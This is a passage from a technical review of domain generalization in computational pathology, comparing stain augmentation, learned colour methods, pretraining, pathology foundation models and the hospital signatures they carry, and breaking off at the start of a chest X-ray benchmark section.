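| ERM, no augmentation | 65.2% (2.6) | 89.3% (2.0) |
| DANN | 64.5% (1.9) | 86.1% (2.1) |
| IRM | 62.4% (3.1) | 88.0% (2.3) |
| CORAL | 62.3% (3.0) | 92.3% (1.1) |
| CutMix | 60.9% (2.2) | 84.7% (2.6) |

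Stain jitter adds 25 points at the test hospital and cuts the gap between ID and OOD accuracy from 24 points to 6. It also makes training more predictable. Judging from the standard errors, single runs vary by about 4 points around their mean with stain jitter and by about 12 without it. Accuracy at the training hospitals rises too, whereas giving up colour lowered it in the stain example at the start. This suggests that cell shape is a good enough cue when training encourages a network to learn it.

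CORAL, IRM and DANN all score slightly below ERM, but the differences are within the noise. (DANN trains the features so that a second network cannot predict from them which hospital a patch came from.) These results agree with the original baselines and are based on twice as many runs.

### Smaller gains from general-purpose methods

RandAugment applies random operations from a fixed list designed for everyday photographs. Gao and colleagues class it as generic, but its ten-point gain may come from its colour changes. The operations listed in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) include changes to contrast, brightness and colour balance as well as rotations and shears, so RandAugment partly overlaps with stain augmentation.

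MixUp blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. LISA applies both operations only to images that share a label but come from different hospitals. The combined image keeps that label but has a mixed stain, which weakens any link between stain and label. LISA beats plain ERM by about 8 points in the table and by about 6 on the official leaderboard (77.1% against 70.8%, with standard deviations of about 7 over ten runs). The improvement is probably real, but most of the drop remains. Mixing two familiar stains also produces only colours within the range that the training hospitals already cover.

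Fish, like the related meta-learning method MLDG, favours weights at which the training hospitals' gradients point in the same direction. It takes trial steps on each hospital's data in turn, then moves the original weights part of the way to where the steps ended. *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), which introduced Fish, trains the network on these slides with ERM first and then switches to Fish. The method worked best when the switch came before ERM had converged. Wizwand's *Tumor detection on CAMELYON17-WILDS (test)*, which collects published scores, lists Fish at 79.5% and an ERM run from the same month at 70.5%. That nine-point gain would be the largest here for a method that changes only the training procedure, but it is about a third of the gain from stain jitter.

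### Which differences between hospitals a model should ignore

Gao and colleagues also offer a theory of why stain jitter works. They sort image features by whether they help to predict the label at any hospital and whether they vary between hospitals. In their scheme, cell shape helps and does not vary, while the orientation of a patch neither helps nor varies. Stain colour varies but does not reliably help at a new hospital. Tumour size and density help but also vary, because they depend on the stage of the cancer and hospitals see different mixes of stages. At two of the training hospitals, most patients had cancer in only a few lymph nodes, while nearly half at the third had more extensive spread.

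Generic augmentation, such as flipping a patch, randomizes features that are distributed similarly at every hospital. Enforcing full invariance removes every feature that differs between hospitals, including useful signs of cancer stage. Targeted augmentation randomizes stain colour but preserves those signs.

The theory concerns linear regression with unlimited patients but only $D$ training hospitals. Each hospital has $p$ hidden attributes, of which $k$ influence the outcome and the rest, such as stain, do not. A model sees only noisy features that reflect these attributes. When hospitals are few, it can learn to recognise each hospital by its stain and recall the outcomes typical of that hospital, which is no help at a new one. If $D < p$, the expected error of ERM at new hospitals exceeds that of the best possible linear model by at least

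$$C\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right), \qquad C = \frac{\tau^2\gamma^2}{1+\gamma^2}\,\|\beta\|^2$$

where $\beta$ holds the effects of the useful attributes, $\tau^2$ is the variance of attributes between hospitals, and $\gamma^2$ is the ratio of that variance to the variance within a hospital. Generic augmentation has the same lower bound, because it does the work of extra patients and the model already has an unlimited supply. A fully invariant model has an excess error of exactly $C$ however many hospitals it trains on, since it has discarded the useful attributes. With targeted augmentation, the excess error falls roughly as $(\log D)/D$ once $D$ is large compared with $k$. The number of hospitals a developer needs then depends on the useful attributes alone, and not on the possibly hundreds of irrelevant ones.

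Gao and colleagues simulate data with 5 useful attributes and 500 spurious ones. With three training hospitals, the lower bound for ERM would be 99.4% of $C$, so ERM would do barely better than a model that ignored every difference between hospitals.

However, the guarantee for targeted augmentation does not cover Camelyon17-WILDS, which has only three training hospitals. It requires $D > 2(k+2)\log(4Dk)$, which means at least 29 training hospitals even if only one attribute is useful. Gao and colleagues note that their bounds are loose, and in the simulations targeted augmentation helps well outside the range their proof covers. The theory therefore gives a plausible reason for the gain on Camelyon17-WILDS but could not have predicted its size.

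There is also no direct test on the slides of whether preserving the signs of stage matters. Gao and colleagues ran such tests on two other datasets, one of wildlife photographs and one of bird recordings, in which the background reveals the habitat. Randomizing the habitat along with the irrelevant parts of the background lowered the average score across species from 36.5 to 34.7 for the photographs and from 37.8 to 33.7 for the recordings. For tumour detection, indirect evidence suggests that preserving the signs of stage doesn't help, because methods that learn to change whatever differs between images, with no instruction to preserve those signs, do at least as well as stain jitter.

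### Learning the colour changes from the slides

*Model-Based Domain Generalization* (2021) describes one such method, MBDG. It first trains an image-translation network on patches from the training hospitals. This network splits a patch into its content and a code for its appearance, and can redraw the same content with a randomly chosen code. In practice the redrawn patches differ mainly in colour and brightness. MBDG then trains the classifier to give nearly the same prediction for a patch $x$ and its redrawn version $G(x,e)$, where $e$ is the code:

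$$\min_\theta \; R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(G(x,e))\big)\big] \le \epsilon$$

The function $d$ measures the difference between two predictions, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. During training, the weight on this constraint grows while the predictions differ by more than $\epsilon$ and shrinks once they differ by less, so the developer does not have to choose a fixed weight.

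With settings chosen at the validation hospital, MBDG reached 94.8% at the test hospital, against 73.3% for ERM and 59.2% for CORAL. But ERM trained only on the original patches, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new colours and how much from the constraint. A further experiment kept the constraint but replaced the redrawn patches with ordinary augmentations, including random changes of brightness, contrast and colour. These also performed well, though the learned changes did best. An experiment on Colored MNIST did the reverse, using redrawn images without the constraint. ERM averaged 36.7% with the original digits and 48.3% with redrawn ones, while full MBDG averaged 68.5%, so the constraint clearly matters for the digits. On the slides, ERM with stain jitter already scores 90.5%, so the constraint and the learned colours together can account for about four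 points of MBDG's score.

*ContriMix* (Nguyen, Juyal and colleagues, 2023) trains two encoders to vary the colours of training patches, without a model of the dyes or a record of which hospital each patch came from. One encoder produces content maps, which give the amounts of several learned substances at each pixel. The other produces attributes, which give each substance a colour. Multiplying the two and adding up the results yields an image, much as dye amounts and absorption values do in stain jitter. ContriMix makes new training images by combining the content of one patch with the attributes of others in the same batch. The loss increases if the content or attributes change when the encoders process the new image, or if a patch's own content and attributes fail to reproduce that patch. A pathologist who checked 80 of the synthetic patches found no artefacts or changes that would hinder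 a diagnosis.

ContriMix reached 94.6% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with leaderboard scores of 70.8% for ERM and 92.1% for stain jitter. Gao and colleagues report a slightly lower score for stain jitter in their paper, 90.5%, but the difference is within the variation between runs.

The 94.6% may be slightly optimistic. It comes from the version that makes four synthetic images per patch, which had the best test accuracy of the five versions tried. The version that makes five images per patch had the best accuracy at the validation hospital, 92.4% against 91.9%, and scored 93.2% at the test hospital. A developer following the benchmark's selection rule would have chosen the five-image version.

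Nguyen and colleagues ran two further experiments that help show how much hospital labels matter. When they forced the software to take attributes only from other hospitals, accuracy was 93.7%, no better than with random mixing. When they trained on fewer hospitals, accuracy fell to 88.8% with two and 86.9% with one. A single hospital's slides evidently vary enough in colour for a network to learn most of what it needs. Accuracy may have fallen partly because there were fewer patches to train on, as they removed whole hospitals without replacing the data. In a 2024 version of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues add that performance is consistent across the test hospital's slides, which matters because there are only ten.

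Style transfer departs further from real stains. *Learning domain-agnostic visual representation for computational pathology using medically-irrelevant style transfer augmentation* (2021) applies it to the same dataset, redrawing patches in the style of non-medical images such as paintings. This keeps the tissue's larger structures but replaces its colour and fine texture with ones unrelated to the diagnosis. Developers don't need to estimate how stains vary, but the method may also remove any diagnostic information in the texture.

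A more recent method searches for the most damaging stain instead of using a random one. *Physics-Grounded Adversarial Stain Augmentation with Calibrated Coverage Guarantees* (Hong, 2026) introduces CASA, which separates the dyes as above, then changes their colours and amounts in five small steps chosen to raise the classifier's loss. The classifier trains on the result. In five runs on the standard split, CASA scored 93.9%, random stain jitter scored 88.4% at its stronger setting, and ERM scored 63.9%. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, CASA's lead over jitter is 5.5 points with a standard error of about 3.3, which is weak evidence that CASA is better. Its gain over ERM on the worst group of patches is more impressive, from 36.1% to 84.9%. Hong describes the main score as slide-level accuracy, whereas the benchmark's usual metric averages over patches, so small differences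 from other papers' scores may mean little.

Hong's experiments show that an adversarial method needs the right kinds of image changes to search over. One that searches for damaging changes in hue, contrast and sharpness scored 56.4%, no better than ERM.

CASA sets the limits on its stain changes from 1,000 training images, and Hong argues that a new hospital's stain will fall within them with at least 95% confidence. The argument uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a statistical bound that assumes independent draws from one distribution. But the 1,000 images come from only three hospitals, and a prediction about a new hospital should count each hospital, rather than each image, as a draw. Counted that way, the same formula would require nearly 900 hospitals to give any limit. CASA may instead succeed because its limits are so wide, allowing the amount of dye to range from almost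 nothing to almost double.

### Directing the network to cell nuclei

Tumour cells have nuclei of unusual size, shape and arrangement, and pathologists look for these signs under any stain. Tomar, Binder and Kleppe (2024), in *Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?*, use this knowledge more directly than colour augmentation does. Before training, a separate network outlines the nuclei in each image and produces a mask, a black-and-white picture that contains nothing else. The classifier must predict the label from the image and from the mask, and a further term pulls its internal features for the two together:

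$$L = \lambda\,\|z - z'\|^2 + \ell(\hat y, y) + \ell(\hat y', y)$$

Here $z$ and $\hat y$ are the image's features and prediction, and $z'$ and $\hat y'$ are those for its mask. Half the time, the software blacks out everything in the image except the nuclei, which makes the two sets of features easier to match. A new hospital does not need masks, because the trained classifier works on ordinary images.

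Tomar and colleagues used the same 50 slides but a harder split. They trained on one hospital at a time and tested on the other four, with ten runs for each training hospital. Their scores are therefore averages over all five training hospitals and are not comparable with those above. They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

Without colour augmentation, ERM averaged 62.4% and the mask method 89.2%. With random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, plus some blurring, ERM rose to 85.5% and the mask method to 91.8%. Colour augmentation gives ERM most of the benefit of the masks, but the masks add another six points. The masks help most when the training hospital's slides are poor for training. ERM models trained at one of the hospitals averaged 74.8% elsewhere even with colour augmentation, and the masks raised this to 90.4%. Removing the mask method's feature-matching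 term lowered its overall average to 87.8%, so that term accounts for much of the advantage over augmented ERM.

### Pretraining helps if the fine-tuning is gentle

ERM can also pass 90% on the standard split without special treatment of stain. A ResNet-18, which has fewer layers than DenseNet-121, reaches 90.2% (standard error 1.1 points over five runs) when it starts from ImageNet weights and trains for about one pass through the data with a learning rate of 0.00001. IRM also scores 90.2% with the same network and equally careful tuning. Both methods use the validation hospital to choose their settings.

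Pretraining alone does not explain the gain. When the learning rate is ten times higher and training lasts 25 passes, the same pretrained network scores only about 70% with either method, roughly what DenseNet-121 scores from random weights. Tuning alone doesn't seem to explain it either, since Gao and colleagues found that choosing a separate learning rate for each method brought no significant improvement when networks started from random weights. The most likely explanation is that features learned from varied photographs are less tied to particular colours, and that a short round of training at a low learning rate leaves them mostly intact. Longer training or a higher learning rate would let the network replace them with features that suit the three training stains.

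Larger pretrained models raise the score further. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on a huge collection of captioned images from the internet. The table lists its results alongside those of the other experiments related to pretraining.

| Network and starting weights | Training hospitals | Without colour augmentation | With colour augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, random | 3 | 65.2% | 90.5% |
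| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1 | 62.4% | 85.5% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet, gentle fine-tuning | 3 | 90.2% | – |
| CLIP | 3 | 96.0% | 97.1% |

Stain jitter adds 25 points to the score of a network trained from scratch and 1 point to CLIP's, so stain jitter and pretraining provide largely the same benefit. The pretrained ResNet-50 still does badly without colour augmentation. It was trained on data from only one hospital, for up to 50 passes, and with no validation hospital for deciding when to stop. Any of these could explain the difference from the ResNet-18.

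These results go against Bándi and colleagues' view that pretraining makes little difference, at least for a new hospital. Pretraining large models on pathology slides instead of everyday images extends the same approach.

When trained from random weights, IRM, an invariance method, scored below ERM in every comparison so far, which left open whether better tuning would put it ahead. With better tuning and better starting weights, both methods improved by 20 points and they tied.

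### Does colour augmentation give away the answer?

Koh and colleagues banned colour-specific techniques from the general track because knowledge of stain would not help with most other datasets, and later results support this reasoning. MBDG gained more than 20 points on tumour detection but only one point over ERM on satellite images from new places and times. Targeted augmentation also helped with wildlife photographs and bird recordings, but Gao and colleagues had to design a new augmentation for each, and the gains over the best alternative were 3 and 6 points, compared with 15 for the slides. The knowledge behind stain jitter also came partly from people who worked on the CAMELYON17 contest, as Litjens and Bándi were among Tellez's co-authors on a 2019 evaluation of stain augmentation.

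On the other hand, developers of pathology software can reasonably use what they already know about stain. Laboratories knew that their slides differed in colour long before this benchmark existed, and stain jitter needs no images from the new hospital. Gao and colleagues argue more generally that developers cannot tell from three hospitals' data which of many differences will matter at a fourth, so they need another source of information, and expert knowledge is a legitimate one.

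This defence is stronger for the knowledge that stain varies than for the knowledge of how much it varies. In Hong's experiments, jitter with $\sigma = 0.05$ scored 80.4% and jitter with $\sigma = 0.2$ scored 88.4%, and textbooks don't give the right value. Gao and colleagues chose theirs using data from the validation hospital, which works only if that hospital's stain differs from the training stains about as much as the next hospital's will.

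Pretrained models also weaken the objection, because CLIP and the ResNet-18 pass 90% without any stain-specific step. ContriMix passes 90% by learning from the slides, though its design, which assigns one colour to each substance, already resembles the physics of staining. A developer can therefore do well on this benchmark without being told about dyes. Still, a high score is weak evidence that a training algorithm would cope with a difference nobody had anticipated.

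In pathology, comparing a new method with ERM plus stain jitter, which scores 90.5% to 92.1%, is more informative than comparing it with plain ERM. A method that varies stain realistically can beat plain ERM by 20 points or more, but this mostly confirms that colour matters. MBDG and ContriMix beat ERM plus stain jitter by two to four points, measured on ten slides from a single hospital.

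## Wider pathology tests: more tasks, more algorithms and foundation models

*Benchmarking Domain Generalization Algorithms in Computational Pathology* (Zamanitajeddin, Jahanifar and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of domain generalization algorithms on pathology images. It covers 30 algorithms and three tasks, only one of which holds out a hospital. Stain augmentation and pretraining on slides ranked highest. Their average lead over ERM was four to five points, compared with more than 20 on Camelyon17-WILDS.

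### Thirty algorithms on three tasks

Zamanitajeddin and colleagues combined 27 algorithms from DomainBed, including ERM, Group DRO, IRM, VREx, CORAL and MLDG, with three from pathology. One of the three adds stain augmentation to ordinary training, and another uses stain normalization instead. The third, self-supervised learning (SSL), starts from weights learned on unlabelled slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive of tumour samples. All 30 use a ResNet-50, and all except SSL start from ImageNet weights.

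The first task is tumour detection on the Camelyon17-WILDS patches, with each of the five hospitals held out in turn and the other four used for training. The second uses MIDOG22, which has 20,552 patches from five tumour types in humans and dogs, each showing either a dividing cell or a cell that looks like one. For the third, Zamanitajeddin and colleagues released a dataset called HistoPantum. They took 40 TCGA slides for each of four cancers (bowel, uterus, ovary and stomach), had a pathologist outline the tumours, and cut out 281,142 patches of tumour and normal tissue. In MIDOG22 and HistoPantum the held-out domain is a tumour type, so a model is tested on an unfamiliar disease as well as any unfamiliar stain.

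The survey *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (Jahanifar, Raza and colleagues, 2023) sorts such differences into four kinds: covariate shift, posterior shift (another name for concept shift), prior shift and class-conditional shift. Prior shift is a change in how common each class is. Class-conditional shift is a change in the appearance of one class, as when tumour cells differ between ovary and bowel but the surrounding tissue does not. Under this scheme, Camelyon17 contains only covariate shift, HistoPantum contains everything except posterior shift, and MIDOG22 contains all four, including posterior shift because pathologists often disagree about which cells are dividing.

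For each algorithm and held-out domain, Zamanitajeddin and colleagues drew three random settings and ran each three times. They then repeated everything on reduced versions of the datasets, which brought the total to 7,560 runs. They used training-domain validation throughout. Their main score is F1,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the positives a model finds, $FP$ its false alarms and $FN$ the positives it misses. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for selected methods, with each method's rank among the 30 by average score on the full datasets.

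| Method (rank) | Camelyon17 | MIDOG22 | HistoPantum | Average | HistoPantum, 3% sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL (1) | 95.2 | 76.1 | 91.7 | 87.7 | 92.0 |
| Stain augmentation (2) | 96.1 | 76.0 | 87.3 | 86.5 | 87.4 |
| ARM (3) | 94.5 | 73.4 | 88.6 | 85.5 | 86.3 |
| Stain normalization (6) | 92.9 | 73.9 | 86.2 | 84.3 | 86.9 |
| CORAL (15) | 95.9 | 74.9 | 78.0 | 82.9 | 85.9 |
| VREx (16) | 93.8 | 74.3 | 80.4 | 82.8 | 87.3 |
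| ERM (17) | 95.4 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 82.6 | 87.3 |
| Group DRO (18) | 94.4 | 74.5 | 78.6 | 82.5 | 86.0 |
| MLDG (21) | 94.9 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 82.3 | 84.2 |
| IRM (24) | 94.7 | 72.9 | 78.9 | 82.1 | 85.8 |

Group DRO, IRM, VREx, CORAL and MLDG all score within half a point of ERM on average. DomainBed produced similar results on everyday images.

ERM's score on Camelyon17 corresponds to an accuracy of 95.6%, about 25 points above the original WILDS baseline, but the two figures come from different tests. In this test, the network starts from ImageNet weights and trains on four hospitals, and the score is an average over all five hospitals instead of the result for only the most visually distinctive one. Stain augmentation adds less than a point to this stronger ERM model, similar to the one point it added to CLIP.

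### Why ERM came seventeenth

ERM ranks low because of its results on HistoPantum, where it trails stain augmentation by 10 points and SSL by 14. It came third of the 30 algorithms on Camelyon17, and averaged over Camelyon17 and MIDOG22 it would rank fifth, one point behind stain augmentation.

The comparison with SSL on that dataset is unfair because the SSL network was pretrained on TCGA slides, and HistoPantum comes from the same archive. Its training had therefore already included tissue images from those laboratories. Zamanitajeddin and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as closer to domain adaptation. ARM, in third place, has a different advantage because it learns to adjust its predictions to each batch of unlabelled test images, which gives it information about the new domain that ERM does not use.

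The scores on the reduced dataset raise a further doubt. With a random 3% of the HistoPantum patches, ERM scored 87.3% instead of 77.6%, and CORAL, IRM and MLDG gained about seven or eight points. More data should not make a model worse at recognising tumours in an unfamiliar organ. A plausible cause is that the networks trained for about 30 passes through the data, so the full dataset involved some 30 times as many weight updates as the sample. As with the less gentle fine-tuning on Camelyon17, the extra updates may have erased useful pretrained features, and validation patches from the training cancers would not reveal the damage.

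If this explanation is right, the methods that beat ERM on the full dataset may have done so mostly by limiting the harm from training too long. On the sample, ARM scores a point below ERM, and stain augmentation scores the same as ERM.

SSL has a cleaner advantage on Camelyon17 when labels are scarce. With 1% of the patches, about 4,560, it scored 93.2%, while stain normalization scored 90.3%, stain augmentation 88.4% and ERM 85.8%. None of the Camelyon17 slides came from TCGA. SSL had no such advantage on dividing cells, where it scored 71.1% and ERM 72.6% with a 30% sample.

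Zamanitajeddin and colleagues recommend starting from a network pretrained on slides and adding stain augmentation along with general changes such as blurring and rotation. They suggest trying ARM or one of three other specialised algorithms only if that fails. The evidence for pretraining and augmentation is better than the evidence for the specialised algorithms. They tried only three random settings per algorithm, compared with 20 in DomainBed, and describe their results as initial findings that more tuning could change.

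The earlier survey had already reported stain augmentation as the best of 28 methods on MIDOG22. This isn't independent confirmation, because Jahanifar was a joint first author of the later comparison. Each of the two runners-up also has the same F1 score in both papers, so the papers probably share those runs.

### The MIDOG challenges: finding dividing cells

Pathologists count dividing cells, or mitotic figures, to judge how aggressive a tumour is. They usually count over about 2 mm² in the hotspot, the area where these cells are densest. Dying cells and dark, shrunken nuclei can look very similar to dividing cells, and experts often disagree. MIDOG (Mitosis Domain Generalization) is a series of public contests in which teams write software to find mitotic figures in unfamiliar material.

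*Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (Aubreville, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2022) describes the first contest, held in 2021, which tested entries on slides from unseen scanners. The organisers' reference model used domain-adversarial training, the same idea as DANN, to keep the network from learning which scanner produced a slide. It reached an F1 score of 0.718, and only four of the 17 entries beat it. *Domain Adversarial RetinaNet as a Reference Algorithm* (2021) reports that the adversarial step helped mainly on unseen scanners and left performance on familiar ones about the same.

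This is one of the few favourable results for an invariance method on pathology slides, and the test suited the method because the main change was the scanner. In the comparison by Zamanitajeddin and colleagues, where the tumour type also changed, DANN scored 74.2% on MIDOG22, slightly below ERM's 74.7%.

The 2022 contest covered new tumours, laboratories and species. Nine teams trained software on six domains, and the organisers tested it on ten others. The best entry scored 0.764. According to *Domain generalization across tumor types, laboratories, and species* (2023), performance fell by a small but statistically significant amount on cat tissue, tumours with spindle-shaped cells and images from a new scanner, all of which were absent from the training data.

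The latest edition with published results took place in 2025. Aubreville, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Mitosis Detection in the Wild*, assembled 122 test cases covering 12 tumour types in humans, dogs and cats. Earlier contests used only hotspots that experts picked, which are tidy areas with few look-alikes. In 2025, the organisers took at least three regions from each case: a hotspot, a random area, and an area that a pathologist chose because it was full of look-alikes or flaws such as folds and blur. Teams submitted complete programs and could run them on the final test set only once, so they could not tune on it.

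The best of the 18 final submissions scored 0.740. If such a program missed as many cells as it falsely reported, it would find 74 of every 100 dividing cells and raise 26 false alarms. The typical entry worked reliably in hotspots, but in the difficult areas the false positive rate rose by 208%, to more than three times its previous level. Performance was also worse on rare tumours and on those whose cells vary widely in shape. A second track, on telling normal from abnormal cell divisions, produced a best balanced accuracy of 0.908. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class.)

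The difficult areas come from the same patients' slides as the hotspots, so a program can fail badly without any change of hospital. A benchmark that holds out a hospital but samples only convenient tissue would miss such failures. Camelyon17-WILDS is similarly poor at revealing false alarms because its classes are balanced.

Aubreville and colleagues found that ensembling, or combining the predictions of several models, raised F1 by 1.5 points on average. Test-time augmentation, which combines one model's predictions on several altered copies of an image, made no meaningful difference. The contests are weaker evidence on training algorithms, because each team chose its own network and augmentation and often used additional data. The winning scores of 0.764 and 0.740 are not comparable, because the later test covered more tumours and much harder tissue.

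### Foundation models still recognise the hospital

The network behind the SSL result is small by current standards. Pathology foundation models are larger, with up to about a billion parameters, and are pretrained on anywhere from thousands to millions of slides, according to *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*. Such a model turns each patch into a list of numbers, called features, and a developer trains a small classifier on them. Pretraining without labels rewards a network for capturing any pattern that recurs in the images, including the look of a particular laboratory, so even very varied slides may not make the features independent of stain and scanner.

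de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested this on ten public foundation models. They took 2,000 patches from TCGA, covering five cancer types and five medical centres, and trained simple classifiers to predict either the cancer type or the centre from the features. With logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, every model revealed the centre more readily than the cancer. From the features of a model called Phikon-v2, it named the right centre 99.3% of the time and the right cancer type 83.0% of the time. For Virchow2, the figures were 95.7% and 78.6%. They also tried a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the majority label of the most similar patches. It identified the cancer type more accurately than the centre for Virchow2, but for no other model.

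A classifier can find a signal even when it plays only a small part in the features, so de Jong and colleagues also measured which signal dominates. For each patch $i$ they found the $k = 50$ patches with the most similar features. They then divided the number of neighbours that share its cancer type, $y$, by the number that share its centre, $c$, with both counts summed over all patches:

$$R_k = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(y_j = y_i)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}(c_j = c_i)}$$

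They call this ratio the robustness index. A value above 1 means patches group by disease more than by centre. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, below its predecessor's 0.84.

A neighbour that shares both cancer type and centre adds one to the top and one to the bottom of this ratio, which pulls the result towards 1 without showing which signal brought the two patches together. PathoROB, a benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues published in 2026, uses a revised index that leaves such neighbours out:

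$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{B}{B + H}$$

Here $B$ counts neighbours of the same biological class from other hospitals, and $H$ counts neighbours of a different class from the same hospital, both totalled over the whole dataset. For example, a tumour patch from Utrecht might have 11 neighbours: seven tumour patches from Utrecht, three tumour patches from other hospitals and one normal patch from Utrecht. The original index for this patch is 10/8, or 1.25. The revised index is 3/4, or 0.75, on a scale where 1 means that all the counted neighbours match by biological class and 0 means that they all match by hospital.

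PathoROB covers 28 biological classes, 34 medical centres and about 100,000 patches, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that developed it with the company Aignostics and others. Classifiers using features from each of 20 foundation models identified a patch's hospital with 88–98% accuracy. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a related benchmark for prostate cancer, cites index values from 0.463 to 0.877 for those models and a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness. Aignostics also sells foundation models, and *Atlas 2* (2026) presents the company's latest as the most robust available, so results from groups with no stake in the ranking are especially useful.

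Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found a weakness in the revised index when they computed it for 20 pathology models on PathoROB's Camelyon patches. Neighbours that share both a patch's class and its hospital do not count towards the index, and most patches have no other neighbours. For every model, fewer than half the patches contributed to the score, and for one model fewer than a tenth did. Two models' scores can therefore be based on largely different patches.

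Their alternative finds the five nearest patches of the same class from other hospitals and the five nearest of the other class from the same hospital, then compares the two groups' average distances from the original patch. The patch's score is positive if the same-class group is closer and negative if the same-hospital group is. The median score was positive for 13 of the 20 models. But even with Virchow2, which tied for the highest median, 13% of patches had negative scores, and with Hibou-L 99% did. The models ranked in nearly the same order as on the old index.

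Grisi and colleagues also included DINOv2-B, a network trained on everyday photographs. Its median score was higher than that of 11 of the 20 pathology models, though it was slightly worse than all of them at telling tumour from normal tissue. Pretraining on slides evidently helps a network classify tissue but doesn't reliably make it less sensitive to differences between laboratories.

### When the hospital signature causes errors

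Features can encode which hospital a patch came from without a classifier using that information. Hibou-L's features mainly reflect the hospital, yet a nearest-neighbour classifier using them identifies tumour with 97% balanced accuracy. This works because each hospital supplied both tumour and normal patches, so a patch's nearest neighbour within the same hospital usually has the correct label.

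When such a classifier made a wrong prediction, De Jong and colleagues checked which centres the neighbours responsible came from. For the two cancers with patches from all five centres, one in five of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre if the centre had no influence. The share was higher for every model, and for the closest neighbours in Phikon-v2 it exceeded 95%. Logistic regression was also more likely to misclassify the patches that this classifier got wrong because of the centre, although it could in principle learn to ignore the features that encode the centre.

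The damage grows when diagnosis is associated with hospital in the training data. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, varied this association in tests of six foundation models on four datasets of skin, breast and lung cancer, each with slides from two centres. They measured it with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). If both centres supply equal numbers of slides and half of all slides are positive, a V of 0.5 means that 75% of slides are positive at one centre and 25% at the other. They kept the number of training slides fixed and always used test slides with a V of 0.

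Accuracy fell as the link became stronger for nearly every combination of model and dataset, so the classifiers were using the hospital signature. Averaged over the whole range of V and all four datasets, balanced accuracy was 85.0% with features from CONCH and 67.3% with features from KAIKO, using the same method to combine patches into a slide prediction. Guessing would score 50%. These averages reflect a model's basic accuracy as well as its resistance to the shortcut. CONCH was trained on images paired with text, and BIFOLD also reports that such models do well on PathoROB. But this advantage isn't dependable, since KEEP, the other model of that type, scored 85.7% on one breast cancer dataset and only 54.8% on lymph nodes, the lowest of the six models.

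Grisi and colleagues likewise found that models with higher median scores lost less accuracy when the training data contained a hospital shortcut. The signature therefore causes errors downstream, and a robustness score partly predicts them. The number of errors depends heavily on the training set. Camelyon17-WILDS gives every hospital the same share of tumour patches, which removes the simplest form of the shortcut and may help explain why pretrained networks do so well there despite carrying the signature.

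None of this directly measures accuracy at an unseen hospital. Carretero and colleagues tested on new slides from the same two centres, so their experiment concerns subpopulation shift. A patch from a new hospital has no neighbours from its own hospital in the training data, so a classifier that relies on the signature will treat it like patches from whichever training hospital it most resembles. The resulting errors will be false alarms if that hospital supplied mostly cancers, or missed tumours if it supplied mostly healthy tissue.

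### Attempts to remove it

ComBat, which geneticists developed to correct for laboratory effects, estimates how each hospital shifts and scales the features, then reverses those changes. Carretero and colleagues tried it on all 48 combinations of foundation model, dataset and slide classifier. It lowered the score in 34 of them and raised it in 14, for an average loss of 0.6 points. It often helped on lymph nodes and nearly always hurt on breast cancer subtypes. Like CORAL, ComBat evens out the averages and spreads of features across hospitals, and it probably shares CORAL's weakness when disease prevalence differs between them. Largely for this reason, De Jong and colleagues had predicted that the hospital's signature would be hard to separate from biology after training.

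The corrections tested with PathoROB worked better. BIFOLD reports that they substantially reduced the risk of errors caused by differences between hospitals, but *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* notes that even combining stain normalization with a correction to the features did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

A third option is to change the foundation model itself. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes extra training aimed at scanner and stain differences. This training raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and also improved performance on other pathology benchmarks. These results suggest that a model need not give up biological detail to lose the hospital's signature. However, a higher index shows only that features from familiar kinds of slides group more by biology. Finding out whether the retrained models also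 make fewer mistakes at a new hospital requires a test with that hospital held out.

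## Eight training methods on chest X-rays and intensive-care records

Developers of pathology models know that differences in stain cause a large part of their problem. Chest X-rays and intensive-care records have no single known cause of this kind, so a training method that works without knowing what differs between hospitals could be more useful there. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested such methods by adapting DomainBed to both kinds of data and comparing ERM with seven alternatives under the same conditions. None of the seven reliably beat ERM on the unaltered data. Some beat it after the researchers added a strong misleading clue to the records, but they still performed far worse than a model trained without the clue.

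Five of the alternatives are Group DRO, IRM, VREx, CORAL and MLDG. The sixth, risk variance penalization (RVP), is a variant of VREx that penalizes the standard deviation of the hospitals' risks instead of their variance. The seventh, IGA, looks for features that, once known, make the hospital's identity irrelevant to predicting the label.

### Training in Boston and Stanford, testing in Alicante

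For the X-ray benchmark, Zhang and colleagues treated four public collections as four domains and used only X-rays taken from the front or back.

| Collection | Location | Role | X-rays | Labelled pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | Training | 249,995 | 7.37% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | Training | 191,229 | 2.45% |
| Chest-Xray8 | Bethesda | Validation | 112,120 | 1.28% |
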